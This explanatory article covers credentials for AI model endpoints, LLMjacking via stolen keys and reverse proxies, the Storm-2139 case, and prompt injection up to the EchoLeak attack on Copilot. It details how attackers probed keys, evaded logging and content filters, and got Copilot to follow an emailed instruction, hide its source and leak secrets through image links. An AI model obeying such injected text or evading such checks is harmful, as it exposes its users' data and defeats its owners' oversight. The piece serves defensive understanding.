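# Prompt injection and unauthorised access to AI-connected enterprise systems: how identity spoofing and stolen tokens expose model endpoints

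## How a program proves its identity to a model service

Outsiders can use prompt injection or unauthorised access to turn a company's AI systems to their own use. Unauthorised access is the older problem and can affect any computer system. Someone gets in without the owner's permission, very often by presenting somebody else's password or key. Prompt injection is specific to language models. An attacker writes text that, when a model reads it, makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of its owner's.

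Many companies send requests over the internet to a large model hosted by a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The provider answers any request that carries a valid key. Companies also increasingly connect the model to their own mail, files and customer records, and the software around the model needs more keys to reach them. A model that takes actions through such connections, such as reading mail or running code, is called an agent. The same software then holds the keys to both the model and the company's data, and it acts on text that strangers can write, so prompt injection can lead to unauthorised access.

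### One request, from the program to the bill

Halden Freight, an invented shipping firm, has built an office assistant for its sales staff. The assistant reads their mail, looks up customers in a database and drafts replies. It uses a hosted model, Anthropic's Claude, for its language ability. At six each morning, before anyone is at work, the assistant sorts the overnight mail. At that hour it is a machine caller, meaning a program that calls a service with no person present.

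The assistant first composes a request to Anthropic's model endpoint, the network address where programs send text to the model and receive answers. Every customer uses the same public address. The body of the request contains the model's name, a limit on the length of the answer, and the text to work on. A few header lines come before the body, and one of them carries the API key, a long secret string that Halden generated in its Anthropic account. In the November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Authentication*, a guide for developers, that line consists of the word "Authorization", the word "Bearer" and the key. OpenAI's *API Overview* gives the same form.

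Encryption protects the request on its way, so an eavesdropper on the network cannot read the key. At the other end, Anthropic's server looks the key up. If the key has expired, the server returns an error with the number 401 and the model never runs. If the key is good, the model runs, the answer comes back, and the cost goes on Halden's bill. OpenAI likewise counts each call against the organisation and project behind the key. (Providers charge by the "token", which in billing means a fragment of text and has nothing to do with the security tokens discussed below.)

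The server has learned only that the caller knows the string. A stranger with a copy of the key would get the same result, and Halden would be billed in the same way. Leonid Yankulin, in *Securing Your Gemini and Google API Keys*, a guide that Google published in May 2026, reminds customers that a key "is not paired with your identity" and that anyone can use it. Such a credential is called a bearer token. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, the internet standard on the subject, define it as a token that anyone who possesses it can use in any way that any other possessor can. The bearer does not have to prove possession of a separate cryptographic key.

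In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched recorded page loads from about 10 million websites for strings that looked like keys to 14 services. They tested the candidates with harmless calls to those services, such as a query for the account a key belongs to. The services accepted 1,748 of the keys, even though the researchers owned none of them. These included 181 OpenAI keys, found in the code of 256 websites.

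Some providers now offer keys tied to a particular user or program. Google says the standard keys for its Gemini models "don't identify a caller" and only tie a request to a project for billing. It now issues a newer type bound to a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person, and has announced that Gemini will reject the standard type from September 2026. Anthropic also recommends keys that act as a named user or service account over its older workspace keys, which act as "no one". The newer keys improve record-keeping because the logs show a name, and they stop working when the company removes that user or account. But anyone who obtains a key can still use it, so a thief who presents a Halden employee's personal key acts as that employee.

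Anthropic and Google both let a customer add a second check by listing the network addresses from which a key will work, so a key copied to a laptop elsewhere fails. But the customer has to switch this restriction on. Customers can also avoid storing a key by having a program exchange proof of identity from its own cloud platform for a short-lived token, though this is still a bearer token. OpenAI offers this exchange, and it became generally available for Claude in June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026).

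### Three credentials in one assistant

Besides the model key, Halden's assistant must hold a token for sales manager Ines's mailbox and a service account key for the customer database. The three credentials differ in what they give access to, how long they last and who can cancel them.

The model key gives access to the model but not, on its own, to Halden's mail or database, and the obvious loss if it leaks is money. A carelessly made key can give access to more. Google warns that someone with a stolen Gemini key may reach private resources as well as run up charges. This could happen, for example, with a key created through Firebase, Google's toolkit for app developers. According to Yankulin, such a key permits calls to 24 Google services, including databases, unless the developer narrows the list.

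Halden chose how long its model key would last when it created the key. Anthropic's options range from three hours to "Never", and nobody can change the setting afterwards. The option to set an expiry is recent; the June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Authentication* states that API keys have no expiry. Halden can disable the key (and re-enable it later) or permanently delete it through its Anthropic account. At OpenAI, a revocation takes effect within a few seconds.

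The mail token comes from OAuth, the standard by which a user or company lets one application act in another without sharing a password. When Ines first set up the assistant, it sent her browser to a Google page, where she logged in and saw what the assistant was asking for, perhaps permission to read and send mail. That list of permitted actions is the token's scope. She agreed, and Google gave the assistant a code, which the assistant exchanged for two tokens. The access token goes in the header of every request to the mail service, behind the same word "Bearer". It usually lasts an hour, according to Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*. The refresh token lasts much longer, and the assistant uses it to get new access tokens when the old ones expire. Google advises developers to store the refresh token for future use.

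The refresh token is therefore the one worth stealing. Microsoft, which uses the same scheme for its own mail and documents, makes refresh tokens last 90 days by default for most applications and issues a new one each time the application uses the old one, so an assistant that runs every morning may never have to ask Ines again. Microsoft does not cancel the old token when it issues the new one, and leaves the application to delete it. A single refresh token can be used to get access tokens for any service that the application has permission to reach on the user's behalf. However, Microsoft binds each refresh token to one user and one application, and an application that runs on a server normally has to present its own secret to use the token. A thief would then need that secret too, but it is often stored on the same server.

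Ines or Halden's administrators can withdraw the assistant's access. She might first try changing her password, but the effect depends on which company hosts her mail. Google cancels both access tokens and refresh tokens when a password changes, with a few exceptions, such as mail sessions already open over the older IMAP protocol, which last until the access token expires. At Microsoft, a refresh token held by a server application remains valid after users change their own passwords, so a new password does not shut out an intruder who has that token.

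The third credential involves no employee. Google Cloud, which hosts Halden's customer database in this example, describes service accounts as representing "non-human users". They have no password and cannot sign in through a browser. Instead, the assistant uses a private cryptographic key, stored in a file, to sign a short statement. It sends the statement to Google and receives an access token in return. This is safer than sending an API key with each request because the private key is never sent, but anyone who copies the file can also sign statements.

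This credential allows the assistant to do anything Halden's administrators have allowed the service account to do. If the account can read the whole customer table, so can the assistant, whichever employee it is working for. The credential also lasts the longest. According to Google Cloud's advice on these keys, they work by default until someone deletes them. Google recommends against setting expiry dates on keys for programs in daily use, because a program stops working if its key expires unnoticed, and suggests replacing the keys regularly instead. That is sound advice for keeping a service running, but it makes the key's security depend on someone remembering to replace it.

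All three credentials have to be cancelled at the service that issued them, because deleting a leaked copy leaves any other copies usable. Demir and colleagues found that people often confuse deleting with cancelling. Two weeks after they wrote to the owners of the exposed keys, the number of keys visible on the websites had fallen by half, from 1,405 to 706, but the number that still worked had fallen by only about a quarter, from 1,175 to 865.

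### Who is calling, and what the caller may do

Each request in this example requires two separate decisions. Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorisation determines what that caller may do. The standard for bearer tokens gives each kind of failure its own status code. If the assistant sends an expired token, the mail service should return 401, which is confusingly labelled "Unauthorized" even though it signals an authentication error. If the token is valid but Ines only granted permission to read, and the assistant tries to send, the service should return 403 with the note "insufficient scope". Scopes also separate one service from another, so a token for Google's calendar does not give access to the user's contacts.

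Neither decision depends on why the request was made. The mail service can verify that it received a valid token and that the token's scope includes sending mail, but the token doesn't record whether Ines wanted to send this particular message to this particular address.

Companies usually strengthen authentication for people by adding a second factor. IDPro, an association of identity-management professionals, sorts factors into three types: something you know, such as a password or PIN; something you have, such as a phone or USB security key; and something you are, such as a fingerprint or face. When Ines logs in, she types her password and then touches a security key plugged into her computer. A thief who tricks her into revealing the password still lacks the security key. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), the US government's technical standard, requires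 two distinct factors at the top two of its three assurance levels. The top level also requires a cryptographic key that nobody can export from the device that holds it.

Even with a second factor, authentication does not strictly prove that the user is Ines. Temoshok and colleagues define it as establishing that someone "is in control of the secrets" tied to an account, which is still a test of possession. The second factor helps because a thief must now get two different kinds of thing, including a physical object in Ines's pocket.

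The check also happens only at login, and after that a token takes its place. When Ines approved the assistant, she passed both factors, Google issued the tokens, and the assistant has relied on that login ever since. Nobody is there at six in the morning to touch a security key, so second factors suit programs badly. The service account never had a login. Google Cloud says that an attempt to use a leaked password will probably fail if the account has two-step verification, while an attempt to use a leaked service account key will probably succeed, because service accounts face no additional sign-in checks.

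### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Unlike the attacks described so far, prompt injection does not require a credential. In the direct form, the attacker talks to the model. For example, a visitor to a shop's customer-service chatbot might tell it to disregard the shop's rules and reveal its private instructions. In the indirect form, the attacker plants instructions in something the model will read later, such as an email, a web page or a shared document.

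Both forms work because a language model receives everything as text. When Halden's assistant sorts mail, its request to the model contains Halden's instructions, Ines's preferences and the contents of the messages, one after another. Providers mark the different parts and train their models to prioritise the developer's instructions. Models tend to do so, but nothing in them guarantees that they will treat a sentence in an email only as information.

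Tools turn this from a nuisance into a security problem. Halden connects its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that Anthropic published in late 2024 for linking models to tools and data. The mail service and the database each have a small program in front of them called an MCP server. Each server provides a list of its actions, described in ordinary language, which the assistant's software passes to the model. When the model's output names an action ("search customers", with a company name), the software forwards the call to the MCP server, which carries out the action using its stored credential. The result returns to the model as more text. The model never needs to see the credentials, but its output determines how the software uses them, and the text each tool returns can shape the model's next output.

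This kind of problem had a name in computer security, the "confused deputy", long before language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true" story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a system directory. Staff gave the compiler permission to write to files in that directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could choose where the compiler wrote optional debugging output, and one user entered the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The request came from the compiler, which had permission to write there, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing file with debugging output.

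The compiler was the deputy. It had legitimate authority, and someone without that authority used it by asking the compiler to act. Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters". It carried one authority from the company and another from the user, and could not specify which one a given action relied on. Hardy found fault with each of the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write to the system directory, but some users had good reason to write there. It could check for the billing file by name, but there were other sensitive files, and someone would have to amend the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare tried a command that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but soon found programs that needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

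Hardy preferred capabilities. Instead of typing a file's name, the user gives the compiler a capability, which is a reference that both identifies the file and carries the right to write to it. A user with no right to the billing file has no such reference, so they can't trick the compiler into writing to it.

Halden's assistant is in the compiler's position, but it acts for more parties. It holds Ines's authority over her mailbox and Halden's authority over the customer table, and it reads text from anyone who has Ines's email address. Its case is also harder, because the compiler did exactly what its code specified and the user supplied only a file name, in a field meant for file names. Injected text is not confined to such a field, so it can change which action the assistant takes, on which data, and where the result goes. Capabilities could still limit what the assistant can reach, but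 they would not show who was behind a request within that limit.

### Three routes in

Attackers of systems like this one can steal the credential, impersonate the program that holds it, or manipulate that program. Real incidents sometimes combine these methods, but a company needs different defences against each.

The simplest way to impersonate a program is to steal its credential. For example, a Halden developer might copy the service account key into a folder of source code that the company makes public a year later. Google Cloud lists public code repositories, storage left open to the internet, email inboxes and backups among the places where thieves look for such keys. Whoever finds the key can use it to sign a statement, receive an access token and download the customer table. If the leaked secret is the model key instead, the finder can use Claude at Halden's expense or sell that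 use to others, a practice that the security company Sysdig named LLMjacking in 2024. Once Halden notices either abuse, it can end it by cancelling the leaked key.

An attacker can be mistaken for the holder without stealing anything from Halden. The attacker registers an application with Google under a name close to that of the office assistant and sends Ines an invitation to reconnect her mailbox. She logs in on Google's own page, touches her security key and approves a familiar-looking request, and Google issues a new, valid token to the attacker's application. The second factor worked, since Ines was the person logging in, but the false claim was about the application. This is identity spoofing, which means making a system (or here, a person whose approval the system relies on) accept a false claim about who is calling. In a more technical variant, which Jones and Hardt list among the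 threats to bearer tokens, the attacker manufactures a token or alters a real one so that a server accepts it. Replacing Halden's existing keys would not help against either version, because the attacker never had them. Halden has to find and withdraw the false grant in the first case, and get the flaw that let the forgery through repaired in the second.

An attacker who can steer the program that holds the credentials does not need to steal them. Suppose an email disguised as a freight enquiry arrives overnight, with a paragraph telling any software that processes it to reply with a list of Halden's largest customers. At six o'clock the assistant reads the message, the model's output calls for a database search and then an email, and the software carries out both. The requests come from Halden's own server, so a restriction on network addresses does not stop them. The tokens are valid, and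 their scopes cover reading customer records and sending mail. The database and mail service logs record two ordinary actions by the assistant. Issuing the assistant new keys would not prevent the same thing from happening the next morning.

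## 2022 to early 2025: leaked keys and the first resale of model access

Before 2024, discussion of attacks on language models centred on two methods, which Sysdig, a cloud security software company, described in May 2024 as prompt abuse and altered training data. Prompt abuse includes the injected instructions described above and attempts by users to get a model to break its developer's rules. An attacker who alters training data adds false or harmful examples to the text a model learns from, so that the model behaves in ways its developers did not intend.

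Either way, the attacker has to make the model do something it shouldn't, whereas someone with a stolen key can use a model that is working as intended while somebody else pays.

Attackers could also combine the two kinds of attack. In a short post on a software blog, Willison (2023) described someone using prompt injection to read a well-known application's secret OpenAI key. The application ran parts of the model's answers as code, so anyone who could steer an answer could run their own code inside the application, which held the key.

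### Free GPT-4 for several hundred strangers

Developers often left keys in code that anyone could read, so most thieves did not need a more sophisticated method. OpenAI released GPT-4, its strongest model at the time, in March 2023, and developers needed an account with a payment card attached to build on it. According to Vice's *People Are Pirating GPT-4 By Scraping Exposed API Keys*, published that June, people on a chat server for ChatGPT enthusiasts were advertising OpenAI keys that they had scraped (collected with an automated search) from other people's code. One of them had got into an account with a usage limit of $150,000 and was offering free access to it through a website and a second chat server with more than 500 members.

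SoS-VO's *Cybercrooks Scrape OpenAI API Keys to Pirate GPT-4*, a digest of the press coverage, adds that this person had been scraping keys since March from Replit, a site where programmers write and share code. It reports that over 800 people were using the keys.

The account's owner could in theory have faced a bill of $150,000, the account's usage limit. GBHackers, relaying the original reporting, describes a screenshot showing $1,039.37 of usage for the month, or about 0.7% of that limit. The owner may have lost more after that. Later estimates of the damage from stolen keys often give only the theoretical maximum, not the recorded usage.

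People were sharing stolen keys for free, not yet selling them. Anyone who hands out a key loses control of it, since each recipient can copy it, pass it on or use it so heavily that the owner notices. To make a business of stolen keys, a seller needed a way to provide access without handing over the key.

Keys could also leak from private storage. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, lets users run their own applications on a service called Spaces. Spaces stores these applications' credentials, including tokens and API keys, as "secrets", according to TechTarget's *Hugging Face tokens exposed, attack scope unknown*. On 31 May 2024, Hugging Face announced in its *Space secrets leak disclosure* that it had detected unauthorised access to Spaces that week and suspected that the intruder had reached some of the secrets.

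Hugging Face revoked a number of its own tokens among those secrets, emailed their owners and advised users to replace any key or token. It also brought in outside forensic specialists. SC Media reports that Hugging Face also abolished tokens belonging to whole organisations, which had made it harder to trace who did what, and planned to phase out its broad read and write tokens in favour of narrower ones.

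In that notice, the company said only that it suspected unauthorised access, and the number of users or applications affected was unconfirmed, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face issues warning after detecting 'unauthorized access' to its Spaces platform*. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how much was stolen, but it does illustrate a difficulty with storing keys at another company. Hugging Face could cancel only its own tokens, so a user who had stored an OpenAI key in Spaces was not safe until they read the warning and acted on it.

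### From an old website flaw to a language model

Earlier that month, Sysdig had published the case for which it coined the word LLMjacking. The attackers got in through a server running an outdated version of Laravel, a toolkit for building websites. The flaw they used had been public since 2021. They copied a cloud account's credentials from the server, entered the account and tried to use a language model.

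They could try this because the large cloud companies rent out language models alongside storage and computing power. Customers of Amazon's service, Bedrock, can call Anthropic's Claude with Amazon credentials, without a key from Anthropic. A credential that a company created to run its website may therefore also give access to a language model if nobody has limited its permissions. The models are off by default, and the customer has to request each one. But Amazon approves some requests automatically and others after a short form, and Sysdig's researchers thought this would slow attackers down but did not consider it a security measure.

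Sysdig also recovered the tools behind the requests, including a script that could test credentials for ten AI services. These included OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, the voice generator ElevenLabs, and the model-hosting services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The range suggests that the attackers were sorting through credentials from many sources and had little preference about which model they could access.

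During this sorting, the attackers tested credentials without making the models write anything. On Bedrock, they sent a request for Claude that was valid except that the maximum answer length was set to an impossible value. If the credentials had lacked permission to use the model, Amazon's server would have returned an "access denied" error. Instead it returned an error about the length setting, from which the attackers learned that the credentials worked and the model was switched on.

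The attackers also queried a setting that showed whether their prompts and the model's answers would be logged. Amazon's standard log records when a call took place, from which network address and to which model, but not the prompt or the answer. A customer has to turn on a separate log to record those, and Sysdig had done so in its own setup.

The script also referred to OAI Reverse Proxy, free, open-source software that lets a thief sell model access without handing over the stolen keys. A reverse proxy is a server that sits in front of other servers and passes requests on to them. Suppose a thief has the model keys of Halden Freight and twenty other companies. The thief loads the keys into the proxy and gives each buyer an address and a password for it. When a buyer sends a prompt, the proxy attaches one of the stolen keys, forwards the request to the provider and sends back the answer.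 If the proxy uses Halden's key, the provider receives that key in the request header, just as it does when Halden's office assistant sorts the morning mail. The buyer never sees the key, so cannot copy it and bypass the thief. If Halden cancels its key, the proxy can keep using the other companies' keys.

According to its documentation, the software will not use an Amazon key that has prompt logging turned on, out of concern for "privacy". Logging would let the account's rightful owner read the prompts sent by the thief's customers.

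Sysdig stated that the attackers intended to sell access to other criminals, but its evidence was indirect. Some requests in the attack carried a software label matching OAI Reverse Proxy, and the key-checking code mentioned it. Sysdig also found a copy of the proxy exposed on the internet, displaying its keys, usage and costs, but had no evidence linking that copy to the attack. Sysdig did not report seeing a sale, and its report allows for another motive, extracting a model's training data. Resale was the more natural explanation for a tool built to share access, and later evidence supported it.

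### Where $46,000 a day comes from

The most quoted number in Sysdig's report is the cost to a victim, over $46,000 a day. It comes from Amazon's price list and usage limits. Claude 2 cost $0.008 per 1,000 tokens of input and $0.024 per 1,000 tokens of output (tokens in the billing sense). Sysdig took the midpoint, $0.016. Amazon's initial quota allowed an account to process up to 500,000 tokens a minute in each region, a region being a group of Amazon's data centres, and Sysdig assumed that the attacker would use four of them:

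- 500 thousand-token units × $0.016 = $8 a minute
- $8 × 60 minutes × 24 hours = $11,520 a day in one region
- $11,520 × 4 regions = $46,080 a day

This figure is a maximum, not a recorded loss, and Sysdig called it the worst case. To reach it, an attacker would have to use the full quota in all four regions every minute of the day without anyone noticing. The midpoint price also assumes equal amounts of input and output. With the same quota, a day of only input would cost $23,040 and a day of only output $69,120. Conversations tend to cost closer to the lower amount, because the software usually resends the earlier exchanges as input with each new message.

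Because the quota applies to the whole account, an attacker who uses all of it also blocks the owner's programs from the model. The dollar figure doesn't include this disruption.

Four months later, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) raised the figure to more than $100,000 a day, on the grounds that newer models such as Claude 3 Opus cost two to three times as much. This is also a potential cost, and neither report includes a bill that a victim received.

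### What people did with the access

The September report is more useful on who was using the stolen access, because Sysdig had been recording prompts and answers since May. Its researchers counted more than 85,000 requests to Bedrock by attackers. Most days brought only hundreds, but 61,000 arrived within three hours on 11 July, or between five and six a second, and another 15,000 came on 24 July.

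Those two days account for almost nine tenths of the total, so they must account for most of the tenfold increase in requests that Sysdig reported for July. A few heavy users, or even one with an automated script, could have produced that increase. Sysdig also reported that the number of network addresses involved doubled over the first half of 2024. This is better evidence that more people were taking part, though Sysdig charted addresses for only one set of credentials. Neither figure is much evidence of how common such theft was across Amazon's customers.

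About 95% of the content was role-play, in which a user talks to the model as if it were a game character, and most of these conversations were sexual. The users often connected through SillyTavern, a free program that provides the chat window and characters but requires users to supply their own access to a model. Long conversations with an expensive model can cost a lot, and according to Sysdig, a market had developed to meet this demand with paid, free-trial and stolen credentials. Customers could connect SillyTavern to a reverse proxy, which gave them access to the model without revealing the credentials.

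Of the prompts, 80% were in English and 10% in Korean. The rest were in Russian, Romanian, German, Spanish and Japanese. One user pasted in the text of a Russian university project about a chatbot that would show students their timetables and grades. Sysdig placed the user at a particular university based on names in the text. Amazon had restricted its services in Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, and Sysdig's researchers believed that the prompts travelled through a bot hosted outside the country. Another user sent a picture of a puzzle and wanted help to get a perfect score.

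These users wanted a good model without paying for it, or without the restrictions that applied to them. But some attackers checked for prompt logging and stayed away when they found it, so Sysdig could read only the prompts of those who had not checked. The sample therefore leans towards careless attackers, and more cautious ones may have had other purposes.

The methods had also changed since May. The first attackers used only models that the account's owner had already enabled, but later ones tried to enable new models. Some now switched off prompt logging instead of avoiding accounts that had it. When Amazon introduced a new way to call its models, attackers were using it within 30 days. One attacker asked a model to write a script that would query Claude 3 Opus continuously, save the answers and start again whenever Claude refused.

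### Storm-2139

In late July 2024, the same month as the spikes Sysdig reported, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' keys to make images that its rules prohibit. The keys were for the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, including the image generator DALL-E. Microsoft named the group behind this Storm-2139.

On 19 December Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia, accusing them of computer fraud, copyright circumvention and racketeering, among other things, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*. The case began under seal, and the filings became public on 10 January 2025, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). The fullest account is in Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended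 Complaint* (2025), filed on 27 February, which names four of the defendants. The details below that come from this complaint are Microsoft's allegations.

Microsoft has given two versions of how the group got the keys. It wrote in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, a blog post about the amended complaint, that members had used exposed credentials "scraped from public sources". This would make the case a larger version of the Replit scraping in 2023. In the complaint itself, however, Microsoft told the court that exactly how the defendants obtained all of the keys is unknown. It alleged a pattern of systematic theft from multiple customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and noted that at least one defendant had a history on a website that traffics in breached data. Both versions could be true if scraping explains only some of the keys. The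 court version is more cautious and leaves open whether the customers had been careless.

The service consisted of two programs. One, de3u, ran on the user's computer and let buyers request images through a simple form instead of writing code. The other was a reverse proxy that the complaint calls "oai-reverse-proxy", essentially the same name as the software Sysdig had found in May. A user typed a description into de3u, which passed it to the proxy. The proxy forwarded it to Microsoft's model endpoint with a stolen key and the other details that identify a customer's account. The proxy then fetched the finished image, saved a copy on a rented Amazon server and sent the result to the user.

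Microsoft alleged that these requests "mimicked authentic" ones. Much of the mimicry consisted of using the key, a bearer credential that works for anyone who holds it. According to the complaint, the tools also used parts of Microsoft's interface that it had not publicly documented, and bypassed a restriction meant to deliver images only to the address a customer had specified.

Users with stolen keys still had to get past Microsoft's filters to produce the images, because Microsoft checks both the descriptions that users submit and the pictures that come back. It also rewrites some descriptions to make them safer. According to the complaint, de3u tried to prevent the rewriting and told the user when the filter had rejected a description. Users could then rephrase and try again until something got through. The older kind of attack, in which someone works on the prompt until the model breaks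 its rules, depended here on the newer one, because the stolen key gave users access and made their attempts appear to come from someone else.

Microsoft sorted the people involved into three tiers. Creators wrote the tools. Providers adapted them and supplied them to users, often at several levels of service and price. Users made the images, many of which were nonconsensual sexual pictures of celebrities. The tiers overlap somewhat, since Microsoft's diagram lists as a provider the person whom the complaint connects with de3u's source code, who appears to live in Iran.

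The other three named defendants appear to live in the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft alleged that the Hong Kong defendant had adapted the proxy for Google's cloud and had what seemed to be stolen Google keys, and that the other two ran versions that gave access to several companies' models. Microsoft also identified a person in Illinois with access to the proxy software, but dropped its claims against that person for the time being to avoid complicating any criminal case. Three of the unnamed users gained access unlawfully, according to the complaint, but do not seem to have made anything that broke Microsoft's content rules. They may only have wanted to use a model at someone else's expense, like Sysdig's Russian student.

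The complaint contains little about the size of the losses. It mentions thousands of harmful images and at least 2,500 acts of circumvention, but alleges only that the financial losses passed the statutory thresholds, such as $5,000 in a year for computer fraud. According to undated slides that appear to come from Microsoft, the company replaced 379 compromised keys and notified the customers. Microsoft also published several emails sent to its lawyers, one of which described a proxy with over 3,500 users and potential thefts of millions of dollars from Azure. That figure deserves little weight because some of the emails came from suspected members of the group who were trying to shift the blame.

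The court has granted only a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the group relied on. Judges issue such orders early in a case to prevent harm while it continues, without settling whether the allegations are true. Microsoft reported that the seizure set members against each other, and that some posted the names, personal details and photographs of the company's lawyers online. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2025), in *Microsoft Takes Legal Action Against AI “Hacking as a Service” Scheme*, called the suit a positive move that might not matter in the end.

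No judgment against the four seems to have followed, so the accusations against them are apparently still untested in court. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's cases with entries up to June 2026, includes this one under the name FizzDogg and mentions only the court order and the website seizure. The list mentions arrests and prison sentences in other cases, so Microsoft would probably have added a ruling in its favour.

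### The customer's name on the account

A company whose key leaked had always risked being billed for someone else's use. Microsoft alleged that the defendants knew their use would drain the balances of the customers whose keys they had taken. Microsoft did not say in the complaint whether it refunded anyone.

The images created a second problem because they had come from the customers' accounts. Under the agreement that Microsoft quotes in its complaint, a customer controls who uses the service and "is responsible for any use" that breaks the terms. Microsoft handles abuse on the same assumption. Software flags suspicious prompts and images, employees may review them, and once they have confirmed enough abuse, Microsoft emails the customer. The customer usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. If it does neither, or the abuse is severe, Microsoft may suspend its access. A firm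 like Halden Freight could first learn that someone had stolen its key from an email accusing it of making sexual images of celebrities.

In the Storm-2139 case, Microsoft treated the customers as victims, and nothing in the complaint suggests that it penalised any of them. But it did so after its own investigation, using evidence that a customer may not have. Microsoft stores prompts and generated content for up to thirty days to detect abuse, unless it has approved a customer's request to turn this monitoring off. On Amazon's service, an account owner has a copy of the prompts only if it turned on an additional log before the theft, and by September 2024 Sysdig had seen attackers turn that log off. The standard log would still list every call made with the owner's credentials, but not the prompts.

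## Prompt injection, 2022 to 2026: using an assistant's own access against its owner

Storm-2139 needed someone else's key to get access. In the same years, security researchers were learning how much an outsider could get from an AI system without a key, just by writing text for it to read.

The first well-known example was harmless. On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted a test of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, on Twitter. The model was asked to translate a passage from English into French, but the passage contained an instruction to ignore that direction and give "Haha pwned!!" as the translation, and the model did so. Willison (2022) discussed the test the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, and Hackaday (2022) credited him with the term "prompt injection" later that week.

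Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an old attack on websites that keep their data in a database. If a website builds database commands by pasting in whatever visitors type, a visitor can type something that the database will run as a command. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as part of the command. Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat" prompt injection.

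### One input for instructions and data

The database fix doesn't work for a language model because the model has only one input, and any labels that developers put around an email are just more text in it. Goodside added a warning to the translation task, telling the model that the passage might contain directions meant to trick it and that it must not follow them. The model then had two conflicting instructions and no fixed rule about which one to follow.

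Developers also cannot simply stop outside text from influencing the model. Workplace assistants rely on retrieval, in which the software searches a company's documents for material related to a question and adds what it finds to the prompt. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that retrieval works because the added text changes what the model writes. An attacker who gets a document into the search results benefits from the same effect.

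The assistant is also supposed to act on some of that text. Suppose a colleague at Halden Freight emails Ines, asking her to send a quote to a customer by noon. A good assistant might prepare the reply. A stranger's email asking for a list of Halden's largest customers has the same form. The emails differ in who wrote them and whether Ines would agree to the request, and the model has to guess both from the text.

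Filters and special prompt formats can make an attack fail more often. But *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Liu, Jia and colleagues compared ten defences in 2024 and found none of them robust.

### From a web page to the office

In the earliest attacks, the attacker was the user. Perez and Ribeiro sorted these attacks into two types in 2022, those that made the model do a different task and those that made it reveal its hidden instructions. Both types could embarrass the company that built the application but posed little risk to other users.

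In *Not What You've Signed Up For*, Greshake and colleagues (2023) showed that the attacker and the user could be different people. According to Reddy and Gujral's summary, the researchers hid instructions in the text of a web page, and a chatbot that read the page followed them instead of its own rules. The attacker no longer needed an account with the chatbot or any contact with it. The victim was a user who had asked about a page without knowing that it contained instructions. Reddy and Gujral also mention hidden text that made Microsoft's Bing Chat try to trick its own users into giving up information, a form of phishing.

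A chatbot that can only browse the web has access to little confidential information, so an attacker must get it from the user. This changed when companies connected assistants to their internal mail and files. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their documents and messages, was in use at more than 10,000 businesses by mid-2024. Anyone who knows an employee's email address can send a message that Copilot may read alongside documents the sender cannot open.

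### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security built a working attack on Copilot, which they called EchoLeak, and reported it privately to Microsoft. This account follows a case study by Reddy and Gujral at George Washington University.

The attacker sends one email, with no attachment or malicious software. Microsoft had a classifier that looked for messages containing instructions to Copilot, so Aim's researchers worded theirs as instructions to the human recipient. It read like a routine business request to compile confidential project files for compliance reasons. It also asked that any answer not mention the email, so that Copilot would not list it as a source.

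Nothing happens when the email arrives, because Copilot answers only logged-in employees. Later, the employee asks Copilot about, for example, the progress of a project. Copilot searches all the mail and files that the employee can read, selects the attacker's email as relevant, and puts it in the prompt with internal material. The model then receives the company's secrets and the attacker's instructions in the same text.

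The attacker still had to get the secrets out. Copilot could not send email on its own, but its answers could include images. A chat window displays an image by requesting it from a web address, which can have extra text added to the end. The instructions led Copilot to write an image address that pointed to the attacker's server and ended with the most sensitive details in the material it was working from. As soon as the answer appeared, the employee's own software requested the image, sending the details to the attacker, and the employee saw what looked like a broken image.

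Microsoft had anticipated this kind of leak and added two safeguards. The first removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers, but it missed links written in a less common format. The second allowed the chat window to load content only from a list of approved sites. The attacker's server was not on the list, but a Microsoft Teams preview service was, and it would fetch any address it received. The researchers therefore routed the image request through that service, which delivered the stolen text to the attacker's server.

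Copilot passed every access check because it never exceeded its permissions. It was allowed to read the files because the employee was. The mail system is supposed to accept messages from strangers, and the chat window was allowed to contact Teams. Copilot was a confused deputy, like the compiler at Tymshare. The classifier, the link filter and the approved list were meant to recognise an attack by its appearance, and the researchers found a form that each of them missed.

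EchoLeak is often called "zero-click" because the employee does not have to open the email or click on anything. The term is accurate but can mislead, since the employee still has to ask Copilot something that brings up the email. The attacker cannot choose the question or when it is asked, and gets only what Copilot retrieved for it. An attacker who wanted one particular document might have to wait a long time, but one who would accept any sensitive information would not.

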